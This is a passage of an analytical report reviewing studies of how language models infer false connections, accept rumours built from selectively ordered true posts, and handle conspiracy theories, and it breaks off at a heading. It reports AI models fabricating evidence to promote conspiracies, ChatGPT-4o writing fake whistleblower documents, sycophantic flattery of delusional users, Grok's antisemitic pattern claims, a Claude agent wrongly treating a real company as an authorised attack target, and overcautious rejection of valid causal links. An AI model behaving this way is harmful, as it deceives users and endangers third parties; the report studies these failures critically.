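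It is a weaker answer for the first step, listing the possible explanations, because everyone in the experiment received all four hypotheses at the start. In the Iraq case, analysts did not consider the correct hypothesis, which was that Saddam Hussein had got rid of his chemical and biological stockpiles years before but remained evasive, partly so that Iran would go on fearing them. The 2005 commission thought it understandable that analysts had not reached this conclusion, but criticised them for not considering it.

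## How language models join facts when they read

Researchers have begun to give language models the kinds of tests that psychologists gave people. Most of the models respond correctly when the evidence for or against a connection is clear, but they tend to accept the connection when the evidence is ambiguous. Some of the experiments exaggerate the problem because they count reasonable inferences as mistakes.

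### Ratings of ambiguous events

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Peihua Mai and colleagues compared nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with people on three tasks. They recruited 100 people for each task and collected 100 answers from each model.

The task closest to a systemic claim used two short stories. In one, your boss and a coworker suddenly exchange more emails the day before you are refused a promotion. In the other, a version of the bed-and-breakfast story from the loss-of-control research, three construction companies raise their prices after their owners' families stay at the same place. Participants rated how far the events might be connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labelled "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. Individual models ranged from 4.14, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1,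 to 6.46, for Llama 4 Scout.

Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the answer the evidence supports, so any higher average counts as an illusion. That is doubtful for the bed and breakfast. Suppose that one joint price rise in four results from an agreement. Suppose also that the chance of all three owners' families staying there beforehand is 10% if the owners are making an agreement and 1% otherwise. The stay then raises the odds of an agreement from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of 77%. On those assumptions, "somewhat likely" is a better answer than "uncertain", and the people's ratings may have been too low.

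A follow-up with four of the models avoided this difficulty by changing the evidence. In one version, the decisions came before the emails and the visits, so neither could have caused them. In another, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay.

| Model | Evidence against a connection | Ambiguous | Evidence for a connection |
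|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models' ratings moved in the right direction, so the models were not just agreeing with any suggested link. But three of them placed the ambiguous stories about four-fifths of the way from a disproved connection to a proven one, while Qwen2.5 placed them about halfway. In signal detection terms, the models can tell strong evidence from contrary evidence, but most use a lenient criterion for the cases in between. No people rated these extra versions, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

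Eight more stories gave similar results, with averages over all ten between 4.54 and 6.17. They have the same weakness as the bed and breakfast story. In one, the manager of a rival restaurant speaks to the health inspector shortly before your restaurant fails its inspection. Contact between an interested party and the person who decides is evidence of influence, though weak evidence.

The written explanations are more worrying than the ratings. Mai and colleagues sorted the explanations from three open models and found that between 24% and 33% treated one event as a cause of another because the two happened close together. Some also assumed that people who exchange many emails must be close, or that the coworker had been working against the narrator.

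### Choosing the side with more reports

In one of the other two tasks, participants read about members of two animal communities and chose which community a teammate should come from. The larger community had 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4. In the other task, they chose between shares in two companies, one with 16 good and 8 bad reports and one with 8 and 4. The ratio of good to bad reports was the same for both options in each task, so Mai and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to choose each option half the time. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time and the smaller company 40% of the time. The models chose them 15% and 31% of the time on average.

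Bayes' rule does not support that baseline. Suppose a judge starts with a flat prior, meaning that every possible share of good reports is equally likely. After g good reports out of n, the best estimate of the chance that the next one will be good is

(g + 1) / (n + 2)

For the larger company this gives 17/26, or 0.654, and for the smaller one 9/14, or 0.643. The larger company is slightly better because its good record rests on more evidence. A judge who always takes the better option would therefore choose it every time, and by that standard the models did better than the people. But someone who initially expected more than two-thirds of reports to be good would rate the smaller company higher. The instructions for the animal task also said there was no right or wrong answer.

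In another, more informative control, the larger side still had more reports, but a lower share of them were good. The table gives the average for the same four models in both versions.

| Test | Estimate for larger side | Estimate for smaller side | How often models chose the smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, equal shares | 0.679 | 0.667 | 17% |
| Communities, larger one worse | 0.654 | 0.667 | 29% |
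| Companies, equal shares | 0.654 | 0.643 | 36% |
| Companies, larger one worse | 0.625 | 0.643 | 43% |

The models chose the smaller side more often once it was better, but still less than half the time, except for Llama 3 8B, which chose the smaller company 57% of the time. The models do seem to mistake the amount of evidence for its strength. The result doesn't quite prove this, because the differences are small enough that a judge who began as if they had already seen three good and three bad reports about each community would still narrowly prefer the larger one, at 63.3% to 63.2%.

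The models made their clearest mistakes when the two communities had 13 reports each, with 9 good reports for one and 7 for the other. No reasonable prior favours the community with 7, yet the models chose it between 20% and 39% of the time. This shows poor sensitivity to a real difference rather than the perception of a false pattern.

### True posts that suggest a rumour

Users more often ask a model to read a collection of posts or documents and report what happened than to rate a connection from 1 to 7. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested what happens when someone has chosen the posts to mislead. They took rumours from six news events of 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash. For each rumour they prepared a feed of true posts,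 selected and ordered to suggest the rumour without stating it as fact.

Each model first read the feed and reported its own conclusions without being told the rumour. It then saw the rumour and answered only true or false to whether the feed supported it. Hu and colleagues repeated this five times for each rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

One rumour held that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The seven posts described, in order, the start of the attack, the officer's presence, a hashtag in his honour and his death. One model concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that the timeline suggested an early encounter, and then accepted the rumour. All five readings ended with the rumour accepted.

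The order of the posts had been mistaken for the order of the deaths. Posts about a police officer killed in the attack would be the same whether he died first or last, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The attack killed 12 people, so someone who knew nothing about the sequence would give Merabet a 1 in 12 chance of dying first. If the first victim was twice as likely as any other victim to be outside at the start, knowing that Merabet was outside would raise that probability from 8% to 15%. In reality, the gunmen shot him as they fled, after killing people inside.

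In a second example, from the siege of a café in Sydney, the posts mentioned hostages at the windows and, separately, a count of 13 people. The model combined these into the claim that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not establish that all 13 were hostages.

Memory of the rumours alone could not explain the models' answers. When three small models were told to judge from the evidence but given no posts, they classified the rumours as true in at most 6% of readings. With the posts, they did so in 57% to 89%. Replacing the real names in the posts with invented ones hardly changed these rates.

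Hu and colleagues also had six small open models read each post alone, and measured how much it raised belief in the rumour. When they removed the most persuasive post from the full feed, the verdict changed from true to false in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But adding the same post to ordinary reports about the event did not consistently raise belief, so its effect depended on the posts around it.

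They then built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. The models reacted to individual posts in much the same way whether the posts together proved a claim or only hinted at it. How strongly a post affects a model therefore doesn't show whether the post is good evidence.

### How far to trust the acceptance rates

The rumours were either false or unverified at the time, and some of the unverified ones were true. One of the paper's examples is the true claim that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam. Accepting an unverified claim on weak evidence is still a fault in judgment, but it doesn't always produce a false belief. The posts in that case also mentioned reports of a conversion, so the model had little left to infer.

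Having to choose between true and false may also have increased acceptance, because "true" is the closer answer for someone who thinks a rumour is 60% likely. In two-thirds of the combinations of model and event, at least half of all readings paired acceptance of the rumour with a confidence of 0.8 or more. But the models gave that confidence for their own first conclusions, before they saw the rumour, so it doesn't show how confident they were in accepting it.

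The full set contains 1,090 rumours, but the published percentages suggest that the main comparison used far fewer. The set lists 126 rumours about Vladimir Putin's absence from public view in 2015, which with five readings each would give 630 answers per model. Yet ten of the fourteen acceptance rates for that event are exact thirtieths, such as 63.3% and 86.7%, which would fit six rumours with five readings each. Similar reasoning gives a number for each of the other events, and the six numbers add up to 158, the same number of rumours that Hu and colleagues use later in the paper after removing duplicates. Acceptance is clearly high even with so few rumours, but the results for single events are rough.

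The differences between models are large enough to matter:

| Model family, from smallest or oldest to largest or newest | Share of rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, full | 83.1%, 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 14B | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |

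Larger or newer commercial models did better, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the 14 models, accepted less than half as many rumours as its predecessor from two generations earlier. The open models, all small by current standards, did not improve with size. A larger model may be better both at building a story out of fragments and at noticing what is missing, and training may determine which ability has more effect.

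### Why a second opinion did not help much

Acceptance was still between 60% and 75%, depending on the model family, when several models voted as a safeguard and at least three of five readings had to agree. Hu and colleagues also gave another model the original posts and all five reports, with their reasons, and asked it to decide. It accepted between 58% and 70%.

Voting was unlikely to work here. If five readers each accept a false rumour 70% of the time and err independently, a majority will accept it 84% of the time, because a vote only corrects mistakes made by a minority of voters. The results were close to the rates for single readings, which suggests that the model usually made the same mistake in all five readings of a rumour. The readings came from one model and one set of posts, so their agreement added very little evidence. The reviewing model was also a weak choice, since it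 was a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had accepted 77% of the rumours when it read the feeds itself.

Such a review could easily mislead a user, because five reports and a favourable verdict look like corroboration.

### Causes in data that show none

Both experiments so far used stories, and a story can contain hints that its author did not intend. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used lists of patients instead. Each list had 20 to 100 entries stating whether a patient took a treatment and whether the patient recovered. In all 1,000 lists, treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, for example 20 of 50 in each group.

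The models acted as doctors or medical researchers and rated how effective the treatment was, with 0 for ineffective, 50 for "quite effective" and 100 for totally effective:

| Model | Average rating | Share of answers that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any answer above 0 as an illusion, which is too strict. With 50 patients in each group, equal recovery rates cannot rule out a real difference of up to about 19 percentage points in either direction. A cautious doctor might therefore answer 5 or 10, but nothing in the lists could justify an average of 76.

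Knowledge of real medicines does not explain the ratings either. Some lists were about paracetamol and fever, where a model has good reason to expect an effect. The models rated lists about invented pairs, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", slightly higher if anything.

The experiment had no human participants, and people also make this mistake in similar tests. The models may have avoided the ends of the scale, as people often do on questionnaires, which would raise every average. All three models date from 2024. Still, the task required only calculating and comparing two proportions, so the results are good evidence that these models based their answers on something other than the numbers. They may have responded to the many patients who took the treatment and recovered, and given too little weight to those who recovered without it.

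### Checking facts without checking their order

Software that checks a model's summaries might catch a false connection before a user sees it. MontageLie, the set of misleading summaries described at the start of this report, tests whether it does. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* illustrates the problem with a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike is violent, they separate, and Amy then goes out with another man. If a summary puts her outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event in the summary happened.

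The researchers gave several checkers 1,303 source texts, each with correct and reordered summaries. They scored each checker by how often it rated a correct summary above a reordered one, so guessing scores 50%. FactScore, running on GPT-4o mini, splits a summary into single facts and looks up each one. It scored 50.5%. GPT-4o mini scored 64.2% when it read each summary whole, the best result for any existing method. A new checker that also compares the order of events scored 65.3%.

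Reading the whole text therefore works better than looking up facts one by one, but it is still unreliable. GPT-4o mini scored 69% when the events were almost reversed and only 59% when a few were out of place. Small ordering errors are probably more common in practice, since a summary with its events nearly backwards would surprise anyone who knew the subject.

Strictly speaking, these summaries contain a false claim, because narrating one event after another asserts that they happened in that order. The Merabet rumour would be even harder to detect, because the posts asserted no false order and the model added one when it read them.

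### Whether more reasoning helps

Models usually do better on mathematics when they reason step by step before answering. Studies disagree about whether this also helps them join facts. When Mai and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their tasks, the models' average rating of the ambiguous stories fell from 24% to 11% above the human average. The gap between models and people in choosing the smaller side also narrowed, from 31 to 20 percentage points for communities and from 9 to 6 for companies. The narrower gap is not clearly an improvement, because the larger side was the better choice on a flat prior.

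*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the rumour experiments, concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. When two small models were asked to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.0% to 81.7% for DeepSeek-R1 7B. However, the paper's main results give DeepSeek's starting figure as 74.9%, which the later paper uses.

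These increases are too small to support the conclusion. If the comparison used 35 Charlie Hebdo rumours, as the percentages imply, the increases amount to about 6 and 12 extra acceptances in 175 readings, which could easily be chance. The comparison between model families is somewhat stronger, although the models differ in more than their ability to reason. The DeepSeek model, which its developers trained to reason, accepted 79% of rumours at 7B and 77% at 14B, while the ordinary Qwen model accepted 67% and 72%.

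*The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) tested models on series of numbers. Reasoning models identified the real rules more often than other models did, but they also asserted nonexistent rules for random series. OpenAI's o3 gave some rules that it had itself identified as wrong. Two of the reasoning models proposed explanations based on atomic numbers, tarot cards, football players and telephone codes, none of which fit the numbers.

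Reasoning probably helps when a model uses the extra steps to look for other explanations, and does harm when it uses them to develop the first one. This would fit most of these results, but none of the experiments tests it directly. Reasoning also cannot recover posts that someone has left out of a feed. At best, a model can notice that the remaining posts do not settle the question, and it has little opportunity to say so when it must choose between true and false.

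### Missed connections and newer models

Most of these experiments can detect only whether a model accepts a connection it shouldn't. In the patient lists no treatment worked, and in the main rumour test accepting the rumour was never correct. A model that rejected every connection would get a perfect score on both.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that models with safety training often reject valid causal links, though they rarely accept false ones. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on ambiguous questions about what would have happened otherwise, because they declined to commit to answers they could have worked out.

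*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a September survey, cites work showing the opposite tendency, in which models claimed causes where there were none. Both reports can be right, because the criterion depends on the model and the wording of the question. Asking how far two events are connected encourages a model to agree, while asking whether a cause has been established encourages caution. The survey also warns that most tests score only the final answer, which makes it hard to find out why a model failed.

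The newest model in the main experiments is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The older results don't clearly show how its successors will behave. Newer Claude models accepted far fewer rumours than older ones, but GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories higher than any earlier GPT model in the comparison, including GPT-3.5, which averaged 4.44.

Hu and colleagues cite a recent case from outside these tests, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. A Claude agent taking part in a cybersecurity exercise concluded that a real company was an authorised target because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither meant that the company had agreed to take part.

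## What chatbots do when users bring them a theory

Users often bring a chatbot a theory rather than documents to read. Researchers have studied these conversations in two ways. In experiments, they instruct the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and measure how much the user's belief changes. In audits, they grade the chatbot's replies without telling it to take a side. The experiments suggest that most chatbots can persuade people about equally well in either direction.

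### Talking people out of a theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes the experiments behind the 20% fall in conspiracy belief that counts against the charge of self-sealing. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They then gave each description to GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to change the person's mind in a three-round conversation, which lasted about eight minutes. In the first study, belief on a 100-point scale fell by 16.8 points more than it did among people who chatted with the model about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. That effect had not faded two months later. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points.

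The facts chatbots present seem to account for most of the drop in conspiracy belief. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, and belief fell by a similar amount. *Just the facts* reports a test of eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them.

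### Does debunking spare theories that are true?

GPT-4 Turbo had to argue against whatever theory a participant named, even a true one. Only 1.2% of participants, or about 26 people, named an unambiguously true theory. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the neutral conversation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Debunking could therefore have reduced belief in true theories more than in false ones, or it could have increased it substantially. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported as an encouraging sign that the model could not talk people out of real conspiracies such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, but the data are too imprecise to support this.

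Costello and colleagues also report that the effects on true and false theories differed significantly, by about 21 points (interval 8 to 33). This is the best evidence that belief in true theories didn't fall. But a difference between two estimates normally can't be more precise than the less precise of the two, so the narrow interval probably depends on an assumption that can't be tested with such a small group.

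True theories, such as the one about MK-Ultra, might survive a model's arguments against them because a model that argues from facts will find few good ones to use. That protection would disappear if the model were willing to invent evidence.

### Theories about events that are still unfolding

For old theories, a model can draw on decades of published rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could debunk theories about recent events, when few facts were available. They ran one experiment with 472 people 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking to the chatbot lowered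 belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts.

The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump. Compared with conversations about older theories, the model relied less on facts and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources. It also told people there was no evidence of a larger plot. That argument is weak so soon after an event, when investigators have had little chance to expose a real plot.

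Participants began with an average belief of about 65 out of 100. That was high given how little anyone knew, so advice to wait for evidence gave them good reason to lower it, but no reason to trust the official explanation more. In the Trump experiment, trust in the official explanation did not reliably rise, which is roughly how people should respond to a reminder that nobody knows much yet.

### When the chatbot argues for the theory

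*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. The researchers told a chatbot to promote the theory to half of the participants and debunk it to the other half. In the first study, they used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. In the second study, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so the safeguards made hardly any difference. In both studies, the rise and the fall were not significantly different in size.

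One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the chatbot might have misled them and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. This participant's confidence then fell to 10%. In the first two studies, average belief also ended lower than it started. This is reassuring, but some participants may simply have been agreeing with the last chatbot they talked to.

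Promotion and debunking differed in some respects. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth study, debunking cut the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, while no model that promoted the theory raised it by more than 9 points. But people in the first two studies rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information.

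### How accurate claims still raised belief

In the third study, GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when debunking a theory, but it raised belief by only 4.55 points when promoting one, compared with 11.9 points without that instruction.

There were two reasons for the drop. First, GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Second, belief rose by only roughly 7.6 points in the other 85%, about 64% of the earlier 11.9-point rise. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the first reason. But the rise would still have been only about 7.6 points if GPT-4o had always complied, so weaker arguments seem to explain more than half of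 the drop.

The remaining rise looks like paltering. A chatbot can palter by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting two true claims side by side so that they seem connected. For example, a chatbot promoting the theory that the moon landing was faked could say that NASA appears to have erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, but omit that recordings of the broadcast survive. The user would be in the same position as the simulated user whose sycophantic chatbot reports only real facts.

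Paltering may not explain the whole rise in belief, because automated fact-checking rated 5.9% of the chatbot's supporting claims as false. But belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, so false statements were probably not the main cause. The third study was exploratory, as the researchers had not registered its analysis in advance.

### Why GPT-5.2 was different

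The fourth study compared four of the most advanced models available at the time. They had their normal safeguards, and their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they had to promote a theory, with GPT-4o for comparison:

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Supporting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
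| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 97% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | 85% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Grok 4 with half the share of false claims, so making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. The other three developers had evidently not trained their models to argue back or refuse, or had tried and failed.

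GPT-5.2's behaviour is clearly better when the theory is false, as most were. In the first three studies, the fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. If the shares were similar in the fourth, GPT-5.2 had to promote a true theory to only about three people. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-5.2 weighed each theory or rejected conspiracy theories in general. Some theories were also hard to classify, such as a laboratory origin for COVID-19, a common topic on which official bodies still disagree.

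### What chatbots do without instructions

Most users talk to chatbots that haven't been told to argue for or against a theory. In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chatbots questions that a "casually curious" user might ask (*Just Asking Questions*, 2026). The questions covered five long-standing theories, such as the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and four about recent news, such as the claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. Some questions were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and others were leading ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

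The chatbots usually countered the theories with facts, slightly more often when the question was leading (78% of the time) than when it was neutral (73%). In single replies, then, they were not simply accepting the user's premise. But products differed widely. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash avoided 36 questions with stock replies. Grok-2 Mini in "Fun Mode" joked that the smoke around the idea that Trump had rigged the 2024 election might mean fire or just burnt toast. It also directed people who asked about the 9/11 theory to websites that promote it.

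The chatbots' responses also varied by topic. They disapproved most explicitly of racist theories and put up the least resistance to theories about President Kennedy's assassination. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies protect users on the subjects most likely to embarrass the companies. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, found a pattern that would fit this. On a five-point agreement scale, open models averaged 2.2 for statements about UFOs and aliens but 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public. The higher score isn't necessarily a fault, because governments do hide things.

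FitzGerald and colleagues treat non-committal answers as a problem. That is fair when a user asks whether Democrats created a hurricane, but less fair for Kennedy's death, about which they acknowledge there are open questions. They fault a ChatGPT reply for mentioning the theory of CIA involvement in its first sentence, although the reply also said there was no concrete evidence for it. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy was probably killed in a conspiracy, largely because of acoustic evidence that the National Academy of Sciences later rejected. A chatbot gives a worse account of the case if it leaves out this history to sound firm.

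They also recommend that chatbots learn to recognise conspiracist styles of questioning, whatever the topic, and answer them with firmly anti-conspiracist messages. This would help with new theories that nobody has fact-checked. But if the style of the question decides the answer, the evidence has no influence on it, and reflexive dismissal would be built into the chatbot.

### Conversations that spiral

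A single reply may not show how a chatbot behaves after an hour of conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the public chat interface and through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use. Research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing.

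In one conversation, a simulated user with doubts about a vaccine had begun discussing cold storage and vial labels with ChatGPT-4o. The chatbot offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about mislabelled vials, then remarked that the result looked like a real leak and offered to add a fake official denial. By then, the chatbot had itself written the documents that made up the "evidence" for a cover-up.

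ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 scored about a third as high as ChatGPT-4o for harmful behaviour, but it still flattered the user almost once per turn, more often than it disagreed.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with a test from that August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model's name had not changed. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately. But a reversal this large means that an audit can be out of date within weeks, and that an API result may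 not describe what the public sees.

The simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

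Software classified the messages and agreed with human judges 78% of the time. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The chatbots commonly restated what the user had said, extended it a little, and then called the result important. A user could easily mistake this for a second opinion, although the chatbot had added no evidence.

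Conversations tended to continue for longer after messages about grand significance. Flattery may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in an idea may both talk for longer and attract more flattery. The logs can't show which explanation is right, or how often ordinary users have such conversations. Moore and colleagues looked for people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the percentages don't apply to chatbot conversations in general.

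### Grok and the surnames

In July 2025 an account using the surname Steinberg posted callous remarks on the social network X about children who died in floods in Texas. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, drew attention to the surname. In other replies it made the systemic claim that people with such surnames kept turning up among radical activists, which it called a pattern. It also praised Hitler. xAI removed posts and apologised on 12 July. It blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, rather than the underlying language model, and said the update had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. The update instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

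The account that started it was apparently fake, but the examples wouldn't have supported the claim even if they had all been real. Suppose that 2% of a country's people have recognisably Jewish surnames and are as likely as anyone else to write hateful posts. They will write about 200 of every 10,000 hateful posts. Someone who collects only those 200 can list true examples of a pattern that doesn't exist. Grok would have had to compare rates to find out whether the pattern existed, but it only listed examples.

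A few lines of new instructions were enough to produce this behavior, which the late 2024 audit gave no reason to expect. In that audit, antisemitic questions were among those that chatbots resisted most firmly, and even Grok's Fun Mode gave no credence to the false claim that Israel was involved in 9/11.

### Denying events that happened

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

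Wired explained the error by saying that models know nothing after their training data ends, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly two days later. The fault is more likely in the automatic step that decides whether to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore given it less computing power. In effect, because of how the claim sounded, the system treated it as false and did not look for the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

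The models' training data should not have influenced the answer. Data that ends in 2024 contains no report of a capture in January 2026 whether or not the capture happened, so the absence of a report isn't evidence either way. The capture of a president is improbable on any given day, which is a good reason to check before telling a user either that it happened or that it didn't.

Researchers seem to have measured how often chatbots dismiss true conspiracy theories much less than how often they accept false ones. In reasoning tests, safety-trained models often reject valid causal links, but those tests were not conversations about real events. Neither FitzGerald and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues asked about a conspiracy that is known to have happened, and very few people in the persuasion experiments named a true theory. So we can't tell from these studies how often chatbots treat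 documented conspiracies such as MK-Ultra as myths.

Graders may also miss the error. Perplexity performed best in FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, and they quote with approval a reply in which it "must firmly correct a misconception" about the attempt on Trump's life. A year later, it denied Maduro's capture just as firmly and in similar language. A grader who had not seen the news could have given both answers the same high mark.

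## What an assistant should say, and when it may act

Perplexity could have told Wired that it had not yet checked whether American forces had captured Maduro. Confirming and denying are not the only options when a user brings a doubtful claim. An assistant has at least five possible responses to a set of facts, and each commits it to more than the one before. The table applies them to the regulator that lost five critical inspectors in a year:

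| Response | What the assistant does | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| List the facts | States that five inspectors left and that all five had written critical reports | A source for each fact |
| Point out a possible link | Adds that the reports may have something to do with the departures, though no source says so | A link that would matter if it were real |
| Offer a hypothesis | Names a purge as one explanation among several | Rival explanations and a rough probability |
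| Assert the claim | States that the regulator purged its critics | A probability above some threshold |
| Act on it | Reports the regulator to the police or a newspaper | A higher probability, and permission |

Even the first response can mislead. If an assistant truthfully writes, "Five inspectors resigned this year. All five had criticised large companies," most readers will think the inspectors left because of the criticism. Putting the two facts side by side already suggests that link, so it is more honest to mention it openly and add that nobody has reported it.

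### A threshold for asserting

Suppose a claim has probability p. Asserting it does harm if it is false, and keeping quiet does harm if it is true. On average, asserting costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and keeping quiet costs p times the cost of a miss. Asserting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In the first case, the journalist asks an assistant, for her own research, whether she should work on the assumption that there was a purge. If she does and there wasn't one, she wastes two days. If she drops the story and there was one, she loses eight days rebuilding it later. She should therefore go ahead if the probability of a purge is above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. Five independent departures made it about 71%, so she should.

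Now she wants an article accusing the regulator's director, by name, of purging the staff. A false accusation could end the director's career. Leaving out a true one does less harm, because she can keep investigating and publish later. If the false accusation is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. The purge is 71% likely, so 29 of every 100 such articles would accuse somebody of a purge that never happened, and the director's personal guilt is even less likely. The figure of 99 is invented, but a ratio of 19 to 1 would still give a threshold of 95%, well above 71%.

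The rule can be a bad guide to wording. A 25% chance of a purge passes the journalist's private threshold, but if the assistant told her "there was a purge", the statement would probably be false. She should weigh the stakes when deciding what to do next, but the assistant should word its claim according to the probability: "about one in four, which is enough to justify two days' work".

The journalist also gains if the accusation is true, while the director is harmed if it is false, so a model inclined to please its user is likely to give too little weight to the harm to the director. A 99% threshold gives no protection if the model's probabilities are unreliable. The model that accepted the rumour about Ahmed Merabet had been very confident in its reading of the posts.

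### Three answers to one user

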